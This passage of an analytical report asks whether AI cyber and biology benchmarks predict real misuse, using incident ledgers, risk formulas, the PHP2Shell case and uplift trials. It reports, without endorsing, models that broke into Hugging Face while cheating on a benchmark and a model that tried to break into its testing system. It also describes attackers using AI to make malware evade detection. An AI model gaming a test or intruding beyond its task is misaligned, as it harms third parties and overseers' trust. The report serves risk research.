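The record of attacks has no jump as clear as that one. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #84* that October 2026 had such an unusual number of serious cyber risks and incidents that some experts called it "Black October". But they include flaws that AI helped reveal as well as attacks, and they do not attribute the cluster to one model's release.

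Comparing models could also help, but only if attackers had equal access to them. Anthropic found attackers using its weaker models up to August 2026, but none using Fable or Mythos. On a graph of Anthropic's models, misuse would therefore fall as scores rose, probably because the company restricts and guards its strongest models more tightly. Safeguards also affect which company's model attackers choose. The hacker in the July case picked DeepSeek because other companies' safety controls had blocked similar misuse.

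Comparing accounts banned by a single company avoids some of these problems. Among the 832 banned accounts, the share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. This rise is consistent with better models making attackers more dangerous, but the attackers had also had six more months to learn, and Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail to assess.

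*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which combines several cyber tests, calls for studies that compare benchmark scores with real-world professional outcomes. A similar study of crime would need data on which model each attacker used. Only 119 of the ledger's 289 entries (41%) name a model.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Testing discrimination requires a deadline for each milestone. A milestone counts as a hit if matching misuse follows by its deadline, and as a false alarm if none does. It is open while the deadline has not passed and no matching misuse is known.

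| Kind of attack | Milestone | First confirmed misuse | 12-month deadline | 24-month deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI runs commands during an intrusion | June 2024 | June 2025 | Hit, just | Hit |
| AI exploits weaknesses with human approval | April 2025 | September 2025 | Hit | Hit |
| AI turns software updates into exploits | April 2026 | November 2026 | Hit | Hit |
| AI helps develop a zero-day exploit | August 2024 | May 2026 | False alarm | Hit |
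| AI works its way through a network | April 2026 | September 2025 | Miss | Miss |
| Fraud with a faked face or voice | None | August 2023 | Miss | Miss |
| AI attacks industrial equipment successfully | By June 2026 | None | Open | Open |
| AI builds zero-day exploits for hardened systems without human help | September 2026 | None | Open | Open |

A 12-month deadline gives three hits, one false alarm and two misses. With 24 months, the false alarm becomes a fourth hit. The faked faces and voices are a miss because none of the roughly fifteen benchmarks in Epoch AI's index tests whether a model can impersonate someone on a call. The earliest such case graded as confirmed in the ledger is from August 2023, when fraudsters used deepfakes in loan applications in Hong Kong.

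Evading detection may be another skill for which benchmark scores did not track real-world misuse. Models scored only about 50% on Irregular's evasion challenges in both February and September 2026. Meanwhile, Anthropic caught the Russian spies it calls GTG-20006 using AI agents to alter malware until security products no longer detected it. Irregular's challenges may test a different kind of evasion, so the two may not be comparable.

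Some sceptics saw GPT-5.5 as a false alarm because it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that harder benchmarks do separate the two models. The sceptics also made their argument within about two months of the launch, and they treated catastrophe as the only harm that counts. A model can make ordinary break-ins easier without causing a catastrophe.

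The table can't show how well benchmarks discriminate, even though it has more hits than misses. With the 12-month deadline, misuse followed three of the four milestones that already count as hits or false alarms (75%) and occurred in both cases without an earlier milestone (100%). Taken literally, these rates would mean misuse was less likely after a milestone. But the table leaves out attacks that models couldn't do and nobody carried out. Adding ten such attacks would cut the second figure to 2 in 12 (17%) and make benchmarks look excellent, and there is no natural limit to how many someone could think of.

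We can use 2024 as a rough substitute. The best models could solve only the easier Cybench tasks that year, and none of the ledger's 27 entries for it describes AI doing attack work. Low scores therefore coincided with an absence of semi-autonomous attacks, but this is a single comparison between an earlier and a later period, so it has the same weakness as the two rising series.

### The Hugging Face break-in

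In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, argues that nobody could have predicted the details, but that the models' ability to do it was unsurprising given earlier tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, could already consistently take over AISI's simulated company network and had found several zero-day vulnerabilities in real products on Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark.

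The models broke into a real company's systems, which partly answers the objection that simulated networks are too easy. But no person chose Hugging Face as a target. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* notes that the attack was not the work of a human hacker or a foreign adversary. The break-in therefore confirms what the models could do, but not that people were misusing them, so it doesn't belong in the table of hits.

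It is also weak evidence of what criminals could do that month. OpenAI had disabled the models' safeguards, and one model was more capable than any it had released. Epoch AI thought that restricting access to the strongest models had kept their overall effect on security mostly positive until then.

High benchmark scores could not have shown that a model would attack a real company without being told to. Epoch AI cites one closer precedent, in which AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible challenge and the model tried to get into the testing system. A warning based on that incident would have been about how models behave, which capability benchmarks do not measure.

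Epoch AI also reports an estimate by AISI and Irregular that GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, had cyber abilities between those of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four to seven months earlier. When open-weight models reach the level of Mythos Preview, attackers will be able to use them without a company monitoring their use. A jump in exploit-based attacks soon afterwards would be much better evidence than the Hugging Face break-in that benchmark scores track harm.

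### Choosing milestones after the fact

Epoch AI made its case after the break-in, when it was easy to see which tests mattered. Hindsight also affects the lead times. Cybench alone can give almost any lead time for GTG-1002, depending on which score counts as the milestone. The scores below come from the Cybench paper, Princeton HAL's *Cybench Leaderboard*, Meserole, and TakeoverBench, a site that collects results on dangerous capabilities.

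| Minimum score on Cybench | First model listed | Release | Lead time to GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | +15 months |
| 25% | o3-mini | Late January 2025 | +7 months |
| 35% | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | +4 months |
| 50% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | −0.5 months |
| 100% | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | −7 months |

For the same benchmark and campaign, the lead time ranges from plus 15 months to minus 7, depending on the score chosen as the threshold. Someone who wanted to praise benchmarks could choose 15%, and a critic could choose 50%, arguing plausibly that a model should solve most of the tasks. The testers also used different scaffolds, which could change a score by a few percentage points and move a model across a threshold.

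The date of a milestone also depends on how many attempts a model gets at each task. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved 35.9% of a slightly smaller set of Cybench tasks with ten attempts at each. Allowing ten attempts would move the 35% milestone from May to February and lengthen the lead time from four months to about seven.

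The choice of milestone also matters for cyber ranges. The milestone for The Last Ones came after the GTG-1002 campaign because it required a complete run. Claude models older than Sonnet 4.5 had apparently already taken something valuable from a few of Anthropic's simulated networks, so a lower threshold would have placed the range milestone before the campaign. If each of the fifteen or so benchmarks in Epoch AI's index had five possible cut-offs, there would be about 75 milestones to choose from, and some would almost certainly fall shortly before any given attack.

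Anthropic's own claim to have seen the change coming has a similar weakness. When it announced GTG-1002 in November 2025, Anthropic recalled its recent argument that cybersecurity had reached an inflection point, partly because evaluations showed cyber capabilities doubling in six months. But it published that argument on 3 October, after it had detected the campaign and spent ten days investigating it, so the argument can't count as a forecast of the campaign.

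Meserole cites a forecast researchers made in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models reached about 80%, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%. He concludes that recent progress was on trend, whereas Epoch AI found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity. The two findings are compatible because they concern different skills, so whether progress looks like an unexpected jump depends on the choice of benchmark. The forecast was about scores, so its success doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the attacks.

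A fairer test would fix the milestone, the scaffold, the number of attempts, the matching misuse and the deadline before anyone knew the outcome. A good first milestone would be OpenAI's declaration on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level. The matching misuse could be an attack in which AI builds working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help. With a 12-month deadline, the declaration would count as a false alarm if no such attack took place by 1 September 2027. Investigators might need several more months to find out whether one had.

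## What stands between a test score and damage

A model can reach a milestone without any matching attack following, because the model's skill is only one of the things that determine how much damage attackers do. For one kind of attack over one year, a simple formula multiplies four factors:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a project from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, applies this formula to nine kinds of attack. One is ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are criminal teams of about ten people who get in through a flaw in a website or device that is open to the internet.

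### A worked example

Murray and colleagues estimate that in a world without useful AI, about 10 such teams each make about 200 attempts a year. About 10% of attempts succeed technically. Around 30% of the victims of those successful attempts pay, and the teams aim for an average ransom of about $100,000, so a technically successful attack brings in roughly $30,000 on average. The table starts from these figures and adds one invented change at a time.

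| Change | Calculation | Ransoms per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 × 200 × 10% × $30,000 | $6 million |
| AI raises the chance of success to 15% | 10 × 200 × 15% × $30,000 | $9 million |
| AI also doubles the number of attempts | 10 × 400 × 15% × $30,000 | $18 million |
| Ten more teams join in | 20 × 400 × 15% × $30,000 | $36 million |
| Faster patching cuts the chance of success to 5% | 20 × 400 × 5% × $30,000 | $12 million |

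The example leaves out repairs and lost business, which can cost a victim more than the ransom. The starting figures are also very uncertain. Murray and colleagues estimate 1 to 40 teams and 75 to 500 attempts per team, so the uncertainty in the number of teams alone is larger than all the changes in the table.

Benchmarks are most informative about the chance that an attack succeeds. If testers also report how much time and money a model needed, those figures help estimate how many attempts attackers can afford. Benchmarks provide very little information about how many people will decide to attack, or about the loss from each successful attack, which depends largely on the victim's backups, insurance and finances.

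Some developers' thresholds refer to these other factors. In Jackson and colleagues' table, the AI company Magic treats a model as critical if, among other things, it cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days at least tenfold. Amazon asks whether a model would let a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Magic's threshold concerns how many attempts attackers can afford and Amazon's concerns how many people could attack, neither of which can be determined from a high score for writing exploits.

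An attack's chance of success depends on more than the skill a benchmark tests. Suppose an attack has ten necessary steps, each with an 80% chance of success. The attack then succeeds 10.7% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and a model that performs one step perfectly raises this only to 13.4%. Now suppose nine steps succeed 95% of the time and the tenth only 17% of the time. The attack is about as likely to succeed as before, but a model that raises the tenth step to 80% raises the total to 50%. The same benchmark result could therefore mean a small increase in damage or a nearly fivefold one, depending on whether the benchmark covers the step most likely to fail.

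### Which parts of an attack the tests cover

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tried to build a test around those difficult steps. The team, at Google DeepMind, had access to records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks. From these and other incident data, they chose seven attack patterns that were common or severe and that AI seemed likely to help with. The seven are phishing, malware, denial of service (overloading a website until it fails), intercepting communications, zero-day attacks and two ways of attacking websites.

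The team then looked for the bottlenecks in each pattern, the stages that have traditionally taken attackers the most time, effort or expertise. They used detailed records of past breaches and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage is relative to the others. Finally, they selected 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs (now Irregular) that test the skills needed at the bottlenecks.

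Rodriguez and colleagues argue that AI's main danger is that it could make the expensive stages of an attack cheap. Finding a zero-day can take an expert months, which has largely limited such attacks to well-funded groups. They propose tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks as models improve, much as statisticians track inflation with a basket of goods. This measure is closer to the damage formula than a plain success rate, because cost affects both the number of attackers and the number of attempts.

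Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including only one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded 40% of the time at avoiding detection and attribution, 30% at developing malware, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. They concluded that existing tests concentrated on exploitation and often overlooked evasion, reconnaissance and keeping access to a breached system, where AI showed more promise.

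The scores are from early 2025 and badly out of date, and the order of the skills has since changed. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra did far better at vulnerability research than at evasion on Irregular's challenges. These challenges were probably different from the earlier ones, but the reversal is large. One possible reason is that a computer can easily check whether an exploit works, which makes exploitation easy to test and train, while avoiding a watchful defender is harder to score.

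The requests attackers make are another guide to what tests should cover. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examine what the holders of the 832 accounts Anthropic banned used Claude for. They sorted 13,873 observed actions into the categories of the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue.

| Activity | Share of accounts | Tests that reward it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding or disabling defences | 84% | A few, such as Irregular's evasion challenges |
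| Developing attack capabilities, mostly malware | 69% | Few, since most score exploits instead |
| Collecting data from a breached computer | 56% | Simulated networks in which the goal is to take data |
| Moving through a breached network | 6.5% | Cyber ranges |

The most common requests are therefore for things that few tests measure, while a cyber range such as The Last Ones mainly tests skills that few attackers used Claude for. Testing a rare activity can still be worthwhile if it is part of the worst attacks. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through a network had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique was as strong a sign of a high score.

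The risk score gives up to 35 points for the attacker's intent and skill, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. It doesn't measure damage, such as how much money or data the victims lost. Claude itself grades the attackers' technical sophistication, and people who use Claude Code get more points than people who use the chat interface. An attacker who asks for help inside a live network will tend to score highly partly because the scoring rules count such requests as dangerous.

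The 6.5% figure may also understate attackers' interest in AI for the later stages. Anthropic may have banned some people while they were still writing malware, before they got into any network. Others may already have had ordinary tools that did the later work well enough. Most of these accounts used models from before the spring of 2026, which could not complete The Last Ones.

The mix of requests did change as the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose to 56%. Between the two halves of the year, requests to develop capabilities fell by 12%, while requests to list the user accounts on a target's systems rose by 8.9% and requests for automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase in risk scores. Still, we would expect this shift in requests if attackers were starting to use AI inside networks as well as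 to prepare attacks. If the shift continues, the skills that cyber ranges test will become more relevant to ordinary attacks.

### Why attackers may not use a capability

A model may be good at something that criminals have no reason to use it for. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four conditions that make attackers more likely to adopt an AI capability:

- It makes their existing work substantially cheaper.
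- It lets them attack many more targets at once.
- People with little technical skill can use it.
- It helps them get past defences, or at least doesn't make them easier to catch.

Phishing seemed to meet all four conditions after ChatGPT came out, yet the surge many expected did not appear in the 2023 data. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that the difficulty of writing emails never limited phishing. An industry group's phishing count dropped after a provider of free web addresses shut down, which suggests that cheap addresses for fake websites mattered more than well-written emails.

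Researchers may also have tested the wrong kind of writing. Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that some scammers deliberately write implausible emails, because anyone who still replies is likely to be easy to cheat. A benchmark that rewards convincing emails would then measure a quality these scammers don't want. A third possibility is that criminals were slow to adopt the new tools, in which case the increase would come later.

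Later data partly support the idea of slow adoption, but they are inconsistent. The industry group's count stayed roughly stable until late 2024. In a 2025 UK government survey cited by Murray and colleagues, fewer businesses reported breaches or attacks than before, mainly because fewer small firms had identified phishing. That could mean there was less phishing, or that the emails had become harder to recognise. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, reported an increase for 2024 to 2025. Among the accounts that Anthropic banned, the use of Claude for phishing fell by 8.6% between the two halves of the year to March 2026, although phishers could have moved to other models. The evidence is compatible with a delayed effect of AI on phishing, but nobody has measured its size.

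Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested chatbots on 100 neutrally worded questions about everyday technical problems that an attacker might have, such as why a script isn't saving its output. Three leading models of 2024 agreed to answer at least 90% of the questions and correctly answered 33% to 55%. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate, because the answers made known techniques somewhat quicker to learn but did not let anyone attack on a much larger scale or let complete beginners carry out whole attacks.

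They warned that the risk would grow much larger if someone released an open-source tool that automated the work after a break-in. By the autumn of 2026, attackers had roughly this kind of tool in ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, which meet the conditions of scale and ease better than a chatbot does. AI agents can also be cheap, judging by the hacker who spent about $50 per breached website. The four conditions reasonably explain why adoption was weak in 2023 and much stronger three years later. They are less useful for predicting dates, since they don't specify how cheap or easy a tool must become before criminals switch to it.

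There is a good argument for testing capabilities that attackers don't seem to want. A change in technology can suddenly make an unattractive method practical, and a broad set of tests would at least show that models could already use it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept this but say researchers can't test everything. They point to adversarial examples, which are images altered so that an AI system misidentifies them. Researchers have studied these for more than a decade, but there are hardly any known cases of criminals using the sophisticated versions to cause harm. People who want to fool a camera usually do something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

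### Who can use the strongest models

The damage formula needs a factor for access when attackers can't freely use a model. In the worked example, AI raises the chance of success from 10% to 15% and ransoms from $6 million to $9 million. If only half of the teams can use the model, the average chance of success is 12.5% and ransoms reach $7.5 million. Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker has full access, because people could still get around the safeguards on leading models when they wrote in 2025. They say the formula should include an access factor as safeguards improve.

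Guru and colleagues describe Project Glasswing, the programme behind the restricted release of Mythos Preview, as a way to study the model's offensive abilities and design safeguards before attackers can use it. Anthropic also blocks some requests to its most capable models in real time, such as those for ransomware, and has a verification programme for security professionals whose work resembles an attacker's. None of the misuse Anthropic had found by August 2026 involved its strongest models, which suggests that the restrictions worked, at least for the activity it could see.

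Restricted release delays attackers' access to a model's capabilities until open-weight models catch up. The open-weight model GLM 5.2 was roughly four to seven months behind Anthropic's models, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the general trend. If open-weight models follow that trend with a lag of four to seven months, they will match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its announcement in April 2026, or between March and June 2027. This estimate is very rough because it relies on one open-weight model and on the trend staying the same. It is also an estimate of when attackers could first run such a model offline, and many might take longer to build the software and buy the computing power to use it well.

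### How quickly defenders respond

AI can also help defenders find and patch flaws, but a patch protects only the people who install it. A patch can also help attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program, as exploit_agent did. Murray and colleagues cite British government findings that criminals can usually get an exploit within a week of a patch's release, and that about 10% of devices may still lack the patch four months later.

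The effect of faster exploit-writing depends on how quickly an organisation installs patches. Suppose AI cuts the time attackers need to turn a patch into an exploit from six days to one. A company that takes three days to install the patch used to be safe and is now exposed for two days. A company that takes four months was already exposed for almost all of that time, so the five extra days make little difference. The damage from a model that scores well on turning patches into exploits therefore depends on how many organisations patch within days but not within hours, which no exploit benchmark measures.

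Murray and colleagues left improvements in defence out of their risk models, reasoning that attackers would probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Many small companies may indeed adopt it more slowly than attackers. But if defences do improve, the estimates should be higher than the actual damage.

### PHP2Shell: wide alarm and few known break-ins

A case from October 2026 shows how AI can help produce a powerful exploit for widely used software. The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that researchers found several bugs in it in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to help develop working exploits. The two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

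PHP's maintainers released patches on 21 October, but word of the flaws had leaked early. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first exploitation attempts came on 17 October and that mass activity began shortly after the patches appeared. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026).

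The internet company Cloudflare soon counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell. But German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked so far (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*; the BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency). On 23 October, dozens of experts told the journalist Jonathan Greig the same. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) adds that most public exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos reported a successful attack, then retracted the report.

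Stronger evidence of successful attacks came a few days later, on 26 October, when the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers had exploited the flaws. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) notes that the extent was unclear and that the feared mass exploitation had apparently not happened. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that, by then, attacks had also succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable.

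In the damage formula, the number of attempts was enormous and the chance of success was close to zero. A benchmark testing whether AI could help build a PHP exploit would have recorded a success, because Calif's exploits worked. But it could not have shown how rarely other people's exploits would work on real servers, which differ in version and settings.

It's hard to say whether the alarm was excessive. The exploits may have been too unreliable for mass attacks, or the warnings may have led people to install patches and take servers offline before attackers improved their methods. Either would lead to few break-ins. Comparing servers patched early with similar ones patched late could help distinguish the two explanations. Arghire also points out that many servers run outdated versions of PHP, so attackers may have targets for a long time.

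As a precaution, Japanese banks took services offline, which inconvenienced customers even if no attacker got in. The damage formula leaves out such disruption because it counts only successful attacks. A forecasting question about "damage from AI cyberattacks" should therefore specify whether it includes losses that AI-assisted discoveries can cause without an intrusion.

### A trial with human attackers

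Researchers have tried to measure the link between AI and harm directly rather than guess at it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill, all below the level of expert attackers, attempted hacking challenges. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and half could not.

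The trial included three attack chains, each a series of linked steps for participants to complete. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most differences in completion were not statistically significant.

The trial was small, so its result is only weak evidence that AI made no difference. If each group had 40 novices and 30% of them would finish with or without AI, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 20 percentage points between the groups about one time in twenty. A real benefit of 10 or 15 points could easily go undetected.

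Other results are relevant to the rest of the damage formula. Novices benefited most on the early questions, and Aguirre and colleagues think that AI gave them basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. If that also happens outside the laboratory, AI could increase the number of attackers. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. People who work faster can make more attempts, although these differences in speed were not significant either.

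Safeguards slowed people down without stopping them. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed at least three follow-ups. A benchmark run with safeguards disabled leaves out this delay.

The trial tested what people with limited skill could do with 2025 models, whereas GTG-1002 had experts who built their own software around Claude. The trial's modest results therefore don't contradict that case, and they don't show what novices could do with the ready-made attack tools of late 2026.

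### From Cybench scores to probabilities

A different approach is to ask experts what a given score would mean for an attacker. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study that did this for one step, creating and deploying malware, in a criminal group's attack on a large American company. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success at this step without AI at 25%. The experts saw five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI model could solve.

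They judged that the models available at the time would raise the malware step's chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. Models have since essentially saturated Cybench. Taken at face value, the second range should now apply, making the malware step 1.6 to 2.6 times as likely to succeed as without AI. If nothing else changed, expected damage from this kind of attack would grow by the same factor.

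But the estimates come from very few people. Seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two of them for misunderstanding what was asked. The experts had 15 minutes per task and saw the tasks in order of difficulty, which some felt had led them to raise their estimate each time.

The range is wide mostly because two discussion groups disagreed. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that real malware development involves many connected problems that CTF challenges leave out, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. For the second-hardest task, the three experts who answered in the more worried group gave 55% or 60%, while the two who answered in the other group gave 33%. More accurate Cybench scores would not have settled this, because the experts disagreed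 about what the scores meant. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more CTF challenges won't help and that researchers should measure the effect on attackers more directly.

### SaferAI's nine risk models

SaferAI later extended this method to whole attacks. Murray and colleagues studied nine cases, ranging from an amateur who redirects invoices to a state agency that steals weapons designs. For each case, they estimated the four factors of the damage formula at three levels of AI: no useful AI, the best models of late 2025, and models that solve even the hardest tasks in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities that companies had paid rewards for finding. They then drew many random values from the estimated ranges and multiplied them to get a distribution of yearly losses.

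The models of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine cases. No single factor was responsible across the cases, so a test that measures only the chance of success would miss much of the estimated increase. Expected damage appeared to fall in the other two cases, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to assumptions that AI would mislead or hinder skilled attackers, and partly to an artefact of how the estimates handled uncertainty.

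Most of the estimates came from AI. Nine human experts worked on the case of ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five security experts, and one human checked its answers for implausible values. Claude also estimated the ransomware case. Its probabilities mostly agreed with the human experts', but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because the formula multiplies the factors, these differences compound, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times Claude's.

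The largest estimated increase from the models of late 2025 was for the amateur who uses phishing, but the two benchmarks provide little evidence about this case because neither tests deception. The estimate relied on the assumption that a model good at hacking puzzles would also be good at researching victims and writing to them. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why attackers made so little visible use of fluent AI writing in 2023. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the phishing estimate is a good reason to follow that advice.

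### Which inputs are measured

The baseline for ransomware against smaller companies mixes measurements with judgements. To estimate the number of teams, Murray and colleagues assumed that 700 groups and individuals carry out ransomware attacks using other gangs' software, and that 200 of these are skilled teams. They then assumed that 40% of the skilled teams went after companies of the right size, that 40% of those both locked and stole data, and that 29% of the teams that did both got in by exploiting a flaw. This leaves about nine teams, which they rounded to ten. Only some of the percentages came from surveys of real attacks.

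The number of attempts was even harder to estimate, because criminals don't report failed attacks. Murray and colleagues estimated 150 a year from how much work a team could do, 350 from the number of known successes, and 400 from how often a team would need a payment to stay motivated. They settled on 200. They assumed that 10% of attacks succeed to get both of the higher figures, so those two are not independent evidence.

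| Factor | What people have measured | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Number of known ransomware groups, and some gangs' membership | How many have the necessary skill, and how many more AI would attract |
| Attempts | Known victims per attacker | Failed attempts, and how many more AI would allow |
| Chance of success | Benchmark scores, and completion rates in RAND's trial | Success rates against real companies, and how a score changes them |
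| Loss per success | Ransoms paid and losses reported | Unreported losses, and whether AI makes each attack more costly |

The effect of AI is a judgement in every row, except where the RAND trial measured it in practice exercises. For the chance of success, judgement and measurement can be roughly compared. The experts in the Cybench study thought that early-2025 models would add 5 to 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of creating working malware. In RAND's trial, mostly newer models added 5 points to technical participants' completion rate on the easiest attack chain. The figures are similar, but the tasks were different, and the trial was so small that its result is compatible with both the worried and the sceptical experts' views. A larger trial could narrow the range for current models, but forecasters would still have to extrapolate or rely on expert judgement for models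 that don't exist yet.

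## What biology's near-empty incident record can show

Biology has many benchmark results but almost no attacks to compare them with. Public reports from 2025 and 2026 document AI use in one foiled poison plot and in a few research projects that worried an AI company. By contrast, Miessler's ledger of AI-assisted hacking gained well over a hundred entries in 2026.

### Exams and declared thresholds

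The best-known biology milestone comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, an exam on troubleshooting virology experiments. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025. According to METR (2026), o3 outscored 94% of the experts on questions in their own areas.

Scores on different exams aren't directly comparable, so Justen (2025) expressed models' results on eight biology benchmarks relative to an expert baseline. For example, o3's virology score was 1.98 times the experts' average of 22.1%. But those virologists can work with viruses in a laboratory, so the exam must leave out much of what makes them capable.

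In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are for models that could substantially help people with a basic science background make or obtain dangerous weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that risk. In its own trial of attack planning, the model raised participants' scores 2.53-fold, below the fivefold rise Anthropic had set as the sign of significant risk. That threshold is hard to interpret, because the group without AI averaged 25%, so a fivefold rise would have meant a score of 125%.

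Since the summer of 2025, OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" in biology, its rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. When it released GPT-5 that August, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. Both companies therefore acted as a precaution, as OpenAI later did with its High rating for cybersecurity.

These ratings were about novices. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were well below being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can't give the same assurance about its 2026 models.

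### Trials with novices

AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of tasks and found that AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly 3.5-fold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, it rose from 5.1% to 27.7%.

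The exception was a long-form virology task, on which novices scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. Both groups had already received the key scientific paper, which suggests that much of AI's help on the other tasks was in finding information.

The laboratory trial mentioned at the start of the report, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave a very different result. It assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, and the models' biological safety filters were off. Participants were told the goal of each task but had to work out how to reach it and which materials to request.

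The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three, as did five without it. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

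A common explanation for the poor results is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people get only from working in a laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a second explanation in the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection, a step they could do on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle.

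But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. That rate may overstate how easy the hands-on step was, since people who chose well may also have been more careful workers. The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might show a larger benefit.

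Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this claim. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, but only nine of all 153 participants finished the three core tasks.

The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI may help users with some university training in biology more than it helps novices, because trained users can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. There appears to be no published laboratory trial with experienced biologists.

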